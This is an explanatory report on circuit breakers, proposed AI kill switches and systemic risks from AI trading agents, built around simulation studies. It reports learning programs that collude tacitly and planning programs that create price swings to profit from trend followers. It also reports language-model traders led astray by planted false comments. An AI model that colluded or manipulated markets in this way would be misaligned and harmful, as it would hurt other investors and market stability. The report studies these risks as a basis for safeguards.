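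Central banks have begun to run joint exercises that examine how firms react to one another. In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, about 50 financial institutions described what they would do in a market shock. The Bank then told them how others had responded and asked them to reconsider. The exercise captured feedback between firms over days, but people supplied the answers, so it did not test trading programs that react in milliseconds. In April 2026 the Bank told Parliament that it was also simulating AI agents to look for herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

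A compulsory joint test of real trading programs would be difficult to organise. Firms guard their code because rivals could exploit it, so a regulator or exchange would have to host the test securely. The programs also change all the time, so a result from March may not apply to the mix trading in June. Even so, a test with rough copies of the main strategies would show whether their combined selling exceeds the available buying, which no firm can find out alone.

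### Pauses for futures, bands for shares and halts for everyone

Circuit breakers don't require anyone to predict how programs will interact. They respond to the price, whatever moved it.

The shortest halts are the futures exchanges' pauses, such as the five-second halt in the E-mini in May 2010. CFTC rules from 2012 require futures exchanges to have controls, such as pauses and halts, that reduce the risk of price distortions.

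In 2013, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares under a system called limit up–limit down. The system sets limits above and below a share's average trade price over the past five minutes, and no exchange can execute trades outside them. For shares priced over $3, the limits are 5% from the average for larger companies and many exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider limits, and some limits double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

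If the average is $100 and the limits are 5%, the share can trade between $95 and $105. If the lowest offer drops to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share halts trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. Accenture could not have traded at one cent in 2010 under this system. But the limits move with the average, so a share can still fall a long way in several steps.

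Market-wide halts cover all US shares at once. They depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the first two levels can trigger only one halt a day. Trading in stock-index futures stops at the same levels during stock-market hours, so sellers can't move to the futures market.

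In 2010 the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the fall of about 9% on 6 May didn't reach it. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest, so today's first threshold would have stopped trading. A 15-minute halt would have been far longer than the five-second pause after which the E-mini recovered. It would probably still have been justified, because many of the worst trades in single shares came a few minutes after the index reached its low.

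### How a pause can help

A trading pause gives slower buyers time to arrive. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 shares of one company immediately. Fast traders will buy 2,000 shares for every 1% the price falls, so the sale would lower the price by 5%. Other investors would buy 12,000 shares at a price 1% lower, but they need three minutes to notice and decide. A five-minute pause lets them place their orders. The auction that reopens trading can then match all 10,000 shares at a price no more than 1% lower.

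A market-wide halt interrupts automatic selling, because programs that sell after a price fall have no new prices to respond to. It also gives firms that stopped trading because they distrusted their data time to check it. An auction matches all orders at one price, so being a millisecond faster brings no advantage and cautious market makers have less to fear from faster traders.

A five-second pause gives a trading program plenty of time to respond, but a person can barely read a headline in that time. A longer pause gives more buyers time to respond, but it also stops investors from trading when they need cash that day or have completed only half of a hedge. A pause will not restore a price that fell because of real bad news.

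Pausing trading on only one exchange can be worse than not pausing it at all. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move, while other exchanges carried on. Lee and colleagues point out that this probably sent automated orders to those exchanges, where fewer buyers were waiting. They suspect that uncoordinated halts in shares, funds and futures made the crash worse. The current bands avoid part of this problem by halting a share on every exchange at once.

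### The rush to sell before a halt

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price.

A fund manager plans to sell some shares gradually over the next hour. Selling them all immediately would cost an extra amount c in price impact. If a halt comes first, the manager expects to sell at a price lower by L when trading resumes. Selling immediately is worthwhile if

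p × L > c

where p is the probability of a halt. If L is 2% and c is 0.2%, the manager should sell at once when the probability exceeds 10%. But that sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises p for everyone else.

The first market-wide halt in the United States fits this account. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, reaching the second threshold, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges had set the thresholds in points when the Dow was much lower, so by 1997 they amounted to falls of only about 4.5% and 7%.

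China provided a more extreme case in January 2016, when new rules paused trading for 15 minutes if a share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in a minute or two. The authorities suspended the system that night. It had been in force for four trading days and had closed the market early on two of them.

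Bad news was also driving prices down in both cases, so the speed of the second fall doesn't prove that people were rushing to sell before the threshold was reached. But thresholds only two percentage points apart gave Chinese investors a clear reason to rush. Once the market had reopened at −5%, one more bad minute of trading could keep them from selling until the next day.

### Over a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

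The single-share bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the halts were in funds. Many companies' shares also opened late on the New York Stock Exchange.

Each of these halts was meant to protect investors in one share or fund, but together they made it hard to value anything that depended on many shares. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 companies, and 20 of them aren't trading. If each of the 20 could reopen 10% lower, the fund could be worth 2% less than its value at the latest prices. A market maker who normally earns a few hundredths of a percent would have to bid about 2% lower to be safe. An arbitrageur who bought the fund couldn't sell the 20 halted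 shares against it to lock in the profit.

As a result, the prices of nearly identical funds diverged. SPY was down about 8% at its lowest. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund, which holds the same shares, was down about 26%.

The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $70 with 10% limits. Its price can rise to $77 before it reaches the upper limit and trading may stop again. If each auction reopens the fund at the limit it has just reached, the next stops are at $84.70 and $93.17. The fund then needs three more halts, which take at least 15 minutes in total, to get back to $100, which every informed trader already knows is the right price. NYSE Arca, where most exchange-traded funds were listed, made this problem worse at the time by keeping reopening prices within a narrow range. The exchanges later changed the process so that the permitted range widens in stages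 if buyers and sellers still can't agree on a price.

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The 7% threshold came into use for the first time during the pandemic sell-off. It halted the market on four days within two weeks.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began (Eastern Time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

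On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. Investors were reacting to a real threat to the economy, so a lasting recovery within minutes was unlikely. Trading resumed in an orderly way after the halts, which is a fairer measure of their success than whether prices recovered. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of these days.

A working group of exchanges and other market firms studied the four halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped to design and run the system, and they couldn't observe how the same days would have gone without halts. Still, the American rules differ greatly from China's. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, three times the Chinese gap, and a second halt would have lasted 15 minutes instead of the rest of the day. Both differences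 make waiting less risky for traders, so they have less reason to rush to trade before a second halt.

### A kill switch for faulty AI models

On 30 June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, although firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank was experimenting with simulations of such agents, and Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets needed guardrails similar to "circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

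This was a research question, not a proposal, though some reports made it sound firmer. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, listed the switches among measures under consideration and saw a potential shift away from the Bank's view that existing rules were enough. Popowicz (2026) reported that by September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

Breeden's question is less hypothetical in Britain than in the United States, because British and EU exchanges pause trading in single shares but have no automatic halt for all shares like the American one. If AI models caused a general collapse in London, a market-wide halt triggered by prices would stop it even if nobody had identified the cause.

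A switch that stops only AI models is much harder to build. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order, but to stop one faulty model, an exchange would also need to know which algorithms rely on it. Several firms may use the same model through different vendors, and one firm's program may combine an AI forecast with ordinary rules for placing orders. Regulators would need to keep an up-to-date register of which algorithms use which models.

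Somebody would also have to decide within minutes that a model was at fault. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop a fault in their own software, and made it worse before they stopped it. In 2010, the E-mini's steepest fall ended within five minutes, and the official explanation came nearly five months later. An automatic trigger would be fast enough, but it would probably have to rely on prices and order flow, which look much the same whether the sellers are faulty programs or frightened people.

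Stopping the models could remove the buyers. Suppose bids for 10,000 shares are spread evenly within 1% of the price, and AI market makers placed 6,000 of them. If their orders are cancelled, 4,000 remain, and a sale of 4,000 shares lowers the price by 1% instead of about 0.4%. RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without causing disorder, but nobody has tested what happens if many firms do so in the same second. Halting all trading avoids this problem because sellers have to stop as well.

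A British switch would also apply only to trading in Britain. A model that trades in London may trade the same companies, or futures on them, in Frankfurt, Chicago and Singapore. Sellers shut out of one market will use another. Currencies have no central exchange where anyone could halt trading, so a switch might not have stopped the fall in sterling in October 2016.

Restarting after an AI kill switch would also be awkward, because an official would have to decide that the models were safe again. Meanwhile, the firms that used them would be holding positions that only those models had been managing. After a price-based halt, trading resumes at a fixed time, since the halt implies nothing about who was at fault.

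## Trading agents that learn or run on language models

A kill switch for AI models matters only if the models trade enough to move prices, and as of late 2026 nobody has a good count of how much they trade. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders, instead of only giving answers. Some trading agents learn a strategy by trial and error. Others run on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, which takes in news and prices as text and writes a decision. Most evidence on how these agents behave together comes from simulations.

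### What is in use and what supervisors say

Some retail brokers, including Robinhood, now let customers' AI agents trade. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% said they used them to help with decisions about their portfolios, though they may have placed the orders themselves.

Professional firms use AI to process market data and generate trading signals, according to *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. But a signal is only one input into a trade, and Breeden said in June 2026 that firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work. The bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based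 on machine learning. That probably overstates how much trading is done by programs that learn, because it is about the usual estimate for all algorithmic trading, including programs that simply split up large orders.

The Bank of England's warnings grew stronger between late 2025 and late 2026. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI yet. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Hall's later warning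 was about possible harm, so it doesn't conflict with his earlier statement that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet.

### How trial and error can lead to collusion

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward for each and gradually favours the actions that have paid best. A simple version called Q-learning keeps a table of estimated payoffs, with one entry for each action in each state of the market. After every trade, the program updates the entry it used:

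new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

If α is 0.1, the old estimate is $10, and the trade earns $20, then the new estimate is $11. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random in case another has become better. It does this less often as training goes on. The owner decides what counts as a reward and how fast the program learns, but doesn't give it a strategy.

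Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, had such programs trade in a simulated market as speculators with private information about an asset's value. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who ignored that information, and "noise traders", who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to value. The programs learned to earn more than speculators competing with one another would, without any agreement or communication.

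A small example shows why speculators can earn more by buying less. Two speculators know that a share is worth 90 cents more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price that both pay by 10 cents.

| | Shares each one buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 3,000 | 60 cents | $900 |
| They collude | 2,250 | 45 cents | $1,012.50 |

Either speculator could earn more by cheating. One that buys 3,375 shares while the other keeps to 2,250 earns about $1,139. If the other then goes back to buying 3,000 shares, both earn $900 a round from then on. The cheater gains about $127 once and loses $112.50 in every later round, so after two of those rounds it has lost more than it gained.

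*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways the simulated speculators sustained this kind of restraint. When the market had little noise, an unusual price was a good sign that somebody had traded too aggressively, and the programs learned to punish this by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot of noise, prices revealed little about who had traded, and the programs colluded by mistake. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of what such trades earn and stopped making them. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, the programs did not collude.

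Collusion made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the example, the price ends up 45 cents below the share's value instead of 30 cents. Colluding speculators could also make a crash worse, because they buy less of an underpriced asset. In the example, they buy 4,500 shares, compared with 6,000 if they compete. If a wave of selling pushed the price below value, there would be less buying to stop the fall.

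Testing one program alone would not reveal this, because its strategy depends on how the others respond. Existing law may not help either. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for evidence that traders communicated or intended to collude, and these programs do neither.

No one knows whether learning programs collude in real markets, because market data do not show which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that such simulations are more credible than laboratory experiments with people, because awareness of being in a laboratory can't affect a program's behavior. That is true, but the simulated market can still differ from the real one. In real markets, new competitors arrive, firms replace their programs and the amount of noise changes from week to week, so programs may not have time to learn the punishments that sustain collusion.

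### Programs that plan and exploit trend followers

The programs in that study only reacted to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents a follow-up study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji of planning programs, which also estimate how their trades today will change the market tomorrow. The simulated market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited funds.

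Suppose a share's value rises from $100 to $102. A few speculators who plan ahead buy together and push the price to $104. Trend followers see the price rising and buy, which pushes it to $106. The speculators sell to them on the way up and on the way back down to $102. Speculators can also sell first, let trend followers drive the price too low and then buy the shares back cheaply.

This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far above value, each speculator has a strong incentive to sell before the others. If the price stays close to value, the others can do little to punish a speculator who cheats. The planning programs found price-based rules that overcame both problems, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that made prices much less stable.

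These results matter for flash crashes because many automatic selling rules amount to trend following. Stop-loss orders, margin calls and portfolio insurance all trigger sales after prices fall. A high feedback gain therefore amplifies accidental shocks and also gives a speculator who can anticipate the selling a reason to create a shock. Sarao misled other traders with orders he meant to cancel, but a program that created a shock this way would be making real trades, so a rule against fake orders would not catch it.

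People may find it hard to defend themselves against such strategies. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets so that some can continue with only human traders if necessary. Dividing markets would also keep some buyers unaffected by a fault in the agents, but would lose some of the liquidity that comes from linking markets.

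### An experiment with a run on a fund

Learning programs can also coordinate on an outcome that hurts them all. Anand and colleagues tested this with a simulated investment fund whose investors could sell their shares back to it. When many investors do this at once, the fund has to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

In the ECB working paper, the fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can redeem. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund must use up assets worth 1.25 to make that payment. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

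2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures how good the fund's investments are, from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.65, staying pays 1.30 when nobody redeems but only 0.85 when the other 29 do. It therefore makes sense to stay if everyone else stays and to redeem if everyone else redeems. Below a θ of 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.76, staying is always better.

The researchers first gave the decision to 30 Q-learning programs, which trained for 500,000 rounds. When the payoff from staying was certain, the programs behaved sensibly. They all redeemed when θ was below a threshold and all stayed when it was above, and the threshold lay in the range where either choice can be right.

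The researchers then made the payoff risky, so that the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff did not change, so an investor who cares only about averages should have behaved as before. But the programs now rushed to redeem together, even when the fund's investments were strong enough that staying was better whatever the others did.

This can happen with the payoffs used in the experiment. If θ is 0.8 and the other 29 investors are redeeming, staying pays 1.31 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. That averages about 1.05, slightly more than the certain 1 from redeeming. At the experiment's learning rate, a single default cuts an estimate of 1.05 to about 0.94. The program then redeems except in occasional random experiments, so the estimate has few chances to recover. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after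 Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and never sat on a cold one again. Each program that switches to redeeming also makes staying less profitable for the rest.

At one decision per trading day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 2,000 years, so a firm would have to train such a program on simulated or historical data. The program's caution would then depend on how many defaults the data happened to include. Firms that trained on the same few crises could end up with programs that overreact at the same time.

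#### Language models in the same fund

The researchers then replaced the learning programs with DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors was a separate run of the model with the same instructions. The model calculated average payoffs, so the risk of default did not skew its choices, and no investor redeemed when the fund was strong.

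When θ was in the middle range, some investors redeemed and others stayed. Anand and colleagues used a second model to analyse the investors' written reasoning and found that they had different beliefs about what the others would do. When each investor instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, their beliefs became more alike and they redeemed at about the level theory predicts. The learning programs still redeemed too often.

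Anand and colleagues treat the language models' disagreement as a source of instability because it makes redemptions hard to predict. But the disagreement may also protect the fund. If 15 of the 30 investors redeem when θ is 0.65, staying pays 1.16, which is more than redeeming pays. Markets are also safer when some traders want to buy while others sell.

However, all 30 investors ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show how a mixture of models would behave. The written reasoning may also not reflect the model's actual reasons for its decisions. Kohli cites a study in which trading agents' stated reasoning was not reliably faithful.

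### Evidence that language models trade alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found much more agreement. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five responses to each situation. They then removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, and measured the correlation between the remainders for each pair of models.

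The correlation was higher for models that scored better on general tests unrelated to finance. It was not significantly different when the same company had made both models. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model. The researchers estimated that averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010, because the models shared so much of their behaviour.

This part of the evidence is only suggestive. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. Weak models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model. Shared behaviour is also not necessarily a shared mistake, since an analyst's view can be a good reason to trade. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that models from different companies will make independent decisions.

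Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As language models replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely, so the models' agreement helps if their information is sound.

The researchers then added eight comments to every model's input in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only language models, the average pricing error was now five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three had done so every time.

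Each simulated market contained only one kind of language model, so this test can't show whether mixing models would have limited the damage. The false comments were also unanimous and never stopped, whereas in a real market somebody usually corrects a false report. The 2013 hoax about explosions at the White House moved prices sharply, but only briefly. A few minutes can still trigger stop-loss orders and margin calls, and the resulting sales stand after the report is corrected.

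#### Why the two experiments differ

Ross and colleagues found that different models agreed, whereas the ECB researchers found disagreement even among copies of a single model. Part of the difference comes from their methods. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model, which removes much of the random variation between runs that the ECB researchers counted.

The tasks also differed. Ross and colleagues mostly asked models what to do about an asset whose value the models could estimate from shared information. The ECB researchers asked the model to guess what others would do when two answers were equally defensible. Language models may therefore trade alike when the same information clearly favors one decision, and disagree when it doesn't. For example, they may react alike to a false headline about a company's value but disagree about whether other investors are about to leave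 a fund.

How an owner sets up a model can matter as much as which model it is. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes simulated asset markets whose traders ran on Qwen3-14B, an openly available model. Price bubbles formed in all 20 runs when the model reasoned before answering, and in none of the 40 runs with reasoning switched off. An owner could easily regard changing that setting as a harmless improvement.

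### The effective number of independent decision-makers

If millions of agents run on a few similar models, the number of agents is a poor measure of how many separate opinions there are in the market. A short calculation gives a better estimate.

Suppose N investors each make trades with variance σ², and the average correlation between two investors' trades is ρ. The variance of their combined trades is the sum of N individual variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ² on average. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average trade:

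σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n completely independent investors would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent investors whose average would vary just as much:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With no correlation, n equals N. But if ρ is only 0.1, a million investors are equivalent to just under ten independent ones. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so adding more investors eventually makes almost no difference.

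Kohli applied this formula to AI agents that manage individual clients' savings, and broke the correlation into three parts:

ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the share of an agent's opinion that reflects its client's own circumstances, c is the correlation between different companies' models, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same company's model. Kohli assumed an h of 0.4 and derived a c of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' estimates. Kohli based H on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of the world total, which makes H about 0.66. These values give a ρ of about 0.49 and an n of about 2.0, so the opinions of millions of agents, taken together, would vary as much as those of two independent investors. Even if every client used a different company's model, n would rise only to 3.5.

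The formula is correct, but the estimate of 2.0 depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured. Kohli tried values from 0.2 to 0.9 in other parts of the study. Putting them into the formula gives very different answers:

| Share of opinion specific to the client (h) | Effective number of investors (n) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 12 |

The usage figures also cover all chatbot use, not just investing. Investment platforms often buy their models through business contracts, where spending is less concentrated, and Kohli's estimate for that market is 2.7. But all these numbers are tiny compared with the number of clients, so the general point still holds.

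### Why common risk rules mattered more than a common model

The agents in Kohli's simulation had only two independent opinions between them, but this was not the main reason they all sold at once.

The simulation contains 20 shares, with returns resampled from those of large American companies between 1990 and 2022. In the standard case, AI agents manage 5% of the market. The agents follow programmed rules rather than running on language models, but their opinions are as correlated as those of real language models. Each day they form opinions about the shares, check their clients' risk and trade immediately. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves.

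Many agents also apply automatic risk rules. Half of them use a volatility target, which reduces a client's shareholdings when prices become more volatile. If the target is 10% a year, for example, the client can keep all the money in shares while volatility is at 10%, but must move half of it into cash when volatility reaches 20%. A separate rule, which 30% of the agents use, halves a client's shareholdings after a loss of 15%.

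Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the whole market over five-day periods. In the worst 1% of periods, this fall exceeded 1.41% when the agents managed 5% of the market, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. This threshold did not rise when more clients used the same model.

A preference for some shares over others usually leads to both buying and selling. Suppose a million agents run on a model that comes to prefer banks to airlines, and each moves $1,000 from one to the other. Together they sell $1 billion of airline shares and buy $1 billion of bank shares, so the effects on the market as a whole roughly cancel out. If each agent instead reduces risk by moving $1,000 from shares into cash, they sell $1 billion of shares and make no matching purchases. Those sales also make prices more volatile, which can lead the agents to reduce risk again.

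Speed also mattered. Kohli compared the AI agents with a traditional automated adviser that used the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The AI agents' tail measure was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the traditional adviser's.

#### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested several remedies by running the same simulated markets with and without each one.

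| Change | Effect on the tail measure |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | No measurable effect |
| More personal advice (h of 0.8) | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| A limit on the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

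Varying the settings was the most effective of these single changes. If 100 agents are all set to sell when volatility reaches 20%, they all sell at once. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 15% and 25%, about half have sold by the time volatility reaches 20%, but on different days, which gives buyers time to return. If volatility peaks at 20%, the other half never sell, though every client still has a risk limit.

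The three measures overlap. They would have reduced the tail measure by 76% if each had worked as well in combination as it did alone. When Kohli used the trading limit alone, it took effect on 14.6% of days, but with the other two measures in place it took effect on only 0.7%. The combination caused clients no measurable loss.

The best intervention depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail measure by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. When every agent sold after a fixed loss, slower trading cut it by 34% and varying the settings had no clear effect. Under this second rule, clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss at different times, so there was less synchronisation to remove.

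Kohli also looked for a warning sign that a supervisor could calculate without seeing individual accounts. The best one combined market volatility, price impact and the day-to-day variation in the agents' total trading. It explained 56% of the differences in later tail losses in simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit it, while the concentration of model providers explained none. Investment platforms could supply the necessary totals without revealing any client's trades, but a supervisor would have to recalibrate the measure on real data.

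### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The conclusion that a common model matters little holds only while agents disagree mainly about which shares to own. In Kohli's own test of misinformation, all agents became wrongly pessimistic about shares for five days, and their selling lowered the market by about 1.2%. The fall was 1.05% when the error affected only the largest provider, which had 80% of the agents, and 0.19% when it affected one of ten equally large providers. Having more providers didn't reduce ordinary synchronised selling, but it greatly reduced the damage from one provider's fault. It didn't help against an error that reached every model, such as the false comments in Ross and colleagues' experiment.

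The reduction from the three measures was more robust. Kohli repeated the test under 14 alternative assumptions, including different price impact, faster and slower recovery of liquidity, and risk rules for every agent, and the reduction was always between 59% and 70%. The size of the original problem is less certain. The average tail measure in the standard case was 1.41% in one part of the study and 1.95% in another, which used different runs.

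Liquidity is a more serious weakness. In most of the simulations, price impact follows a square-root rule, so the agents' selling tends to limit itself. Kohli also tried a version in which turbulence could double the impact of a sale. The tail measure rose to 2.47%, well above either figure for the standard case, though the three protective measures still cut it by 70%. When turbulence could triple the impact, one of three simulated markets collapsed, but none did with the protective measures in place. In 2010, market makers withdrew and left some shares with almost no bids, so the severe version is plausible.

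The simulation also leaves out most of the people and firms who would respond to the agents. It represents other investors only through their effect on price impact. Real arbitrageurs might buy when the agents push prices too low, or they might guess what the agents are about to sell and sell first, as some institutions did with the portfolio insurers in 1987. Planning programs like those in Dou and colleagues' study would be well suited to selling ahead of the agents.

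AI agents are also still far from managing 5% of the market. The largest digital investment adviser that Kohli cites has $344.6 billion under advice. That would be 5% of a market worth about $7 trillion, and the American market is many times larger. Kohli notes that there is not yet any large-scale data on agents' trading.

Replays of past crises suggest that the harm would vary a lot between crises. If the agents had managed 10% of the market, the 2020 crash would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. The 2008 fall would have been 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and began to buy again before prices reached the bottom. The danger is therefore greatest in fast crashes. But the simulation advances one day at a time and has no order book, so it can't reproduce a ten-minute crash.

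## What markets show about large populations of reliable AI agents

Markets are the best-documented case of harm from many programs that each worked as designed. AI agents that answer customers, screen job applicants or change software may soon be as numerous as trading programs. Together, reliable agents can cause serious harm in three ways: independent errors can add up, a common cause can make many agents fail at once, and agents that all meet their specifications can interact badly. Testing agents one at a time is not enough to distinguish between these three.

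### Ten failures a day or 10,000 at once

Suppose 10,000 agents each fail on 0.1% of days. If they fail independently, an average of ten fail each day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. On about three days in four, between 7 and 13 agents fail. A day with 30 or more failures would come roughly once in 11,000 years, so an owner with enough staff to fix 30 failures a day can expect to keep up.

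Now suppose all the failures share one cause, such as a fault in the model that every agent runs on. All 10,000 agents then fail on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other 999.

| | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's record | Fails 1 day in 1,000 | Fails 1 day in 1,000 |
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 316 |
| Ordinary day | 7 to 13 failures | No failures |
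| Worst day in 1,000 | About 21 failures | Probably 10,000 failures |

Testing an agent alone shows how often it fails, but not which other agents fail on the same day. Agents that share a fault can therefore get the same score as agents that fail independently. Watching all the agents together on an ordinary day is misleading, because the ones that share a fault have no failures and look safer.

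A mixture of independent and common failures is even harder to recognise. Suppose each agent fails independently on 0.09% of days, and a common fault stops all of them on another 0.01%. Until the common fault occurs, the owner sees about nine failures a day, and the daily count varies as it would if all failures were independent. The common fault occurs about once in 27 years, so there is an 83% chance that five years of complete records won't include it.

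Small errors can also add up when each agent in a chain works from the previous agent's output. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which someone testing a single rewrite might accept. Newer models probably lose less, but their losses would still compound.

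### When every agent passes and the system fails

Suppose 10,000 households in one area each have an agent that charges their electric car. Each agent is instructed to fill the battery by 7 a.m. at the lowest possible cost. Charging takes two hours at 7 kilowatts, and electricity is cheapest from 2 to 4 a.m., so every agent starts at 2 a.m. Together they draw 70 megawatts from a local network that can carry 40, and the power goes out.

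When tested alone, each of the 10,000 agents fully charges its car on time at the lowest possible cost every night, so the measured failure rate is zero. More tests of this kind can't reveal the harm, because it depends on how many other cars are charging, just as the feedback gain in a market depends on how many other rules are selling. Adding "do not overload the network" to the specification wouldn't help much either, since a single agent can't see how much power the others are about to draw.

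Hammond and colleagues make the same point about networks of AI systems in general, using the 2010 flash crash as their example of a destabilising feedback loop. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through scenarios for an electricity grid in which trading agents follow one another or learn to collude without communicating. It also describes how agents in a welfare system could end up scoring citizens without being asked to. These scenarios are thought experiments, so they show how such harm could arise but not how likely it is.

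### Why more agents don't dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turned the common-cause case into a general result. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but were writing for themselves. In their model, the harm that one agent causes in a given period is

L = aJ + ξ

Here J is a common shock, which equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The agent's exposure to the shock is a, and ξ is the harm from its independent errors. As the number of agents grows, the average harm from independent errors approaches its mean, μ, but the common shock does not average out.

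Nagaraj and Lee measured risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst few periods. If the worst periods are a share w of all periods, p is no larger than w and the agents' average exposure is 1, then the expected shortfall per agent approaches

Mp/w + μ

In their example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and w is 5%. All the periods with a shock fall within the worst 5% and make up three-fifths of it, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The average harm over all periods is 0.18. The expected shortfall never drops below 0.75, however many agents the owner adds.

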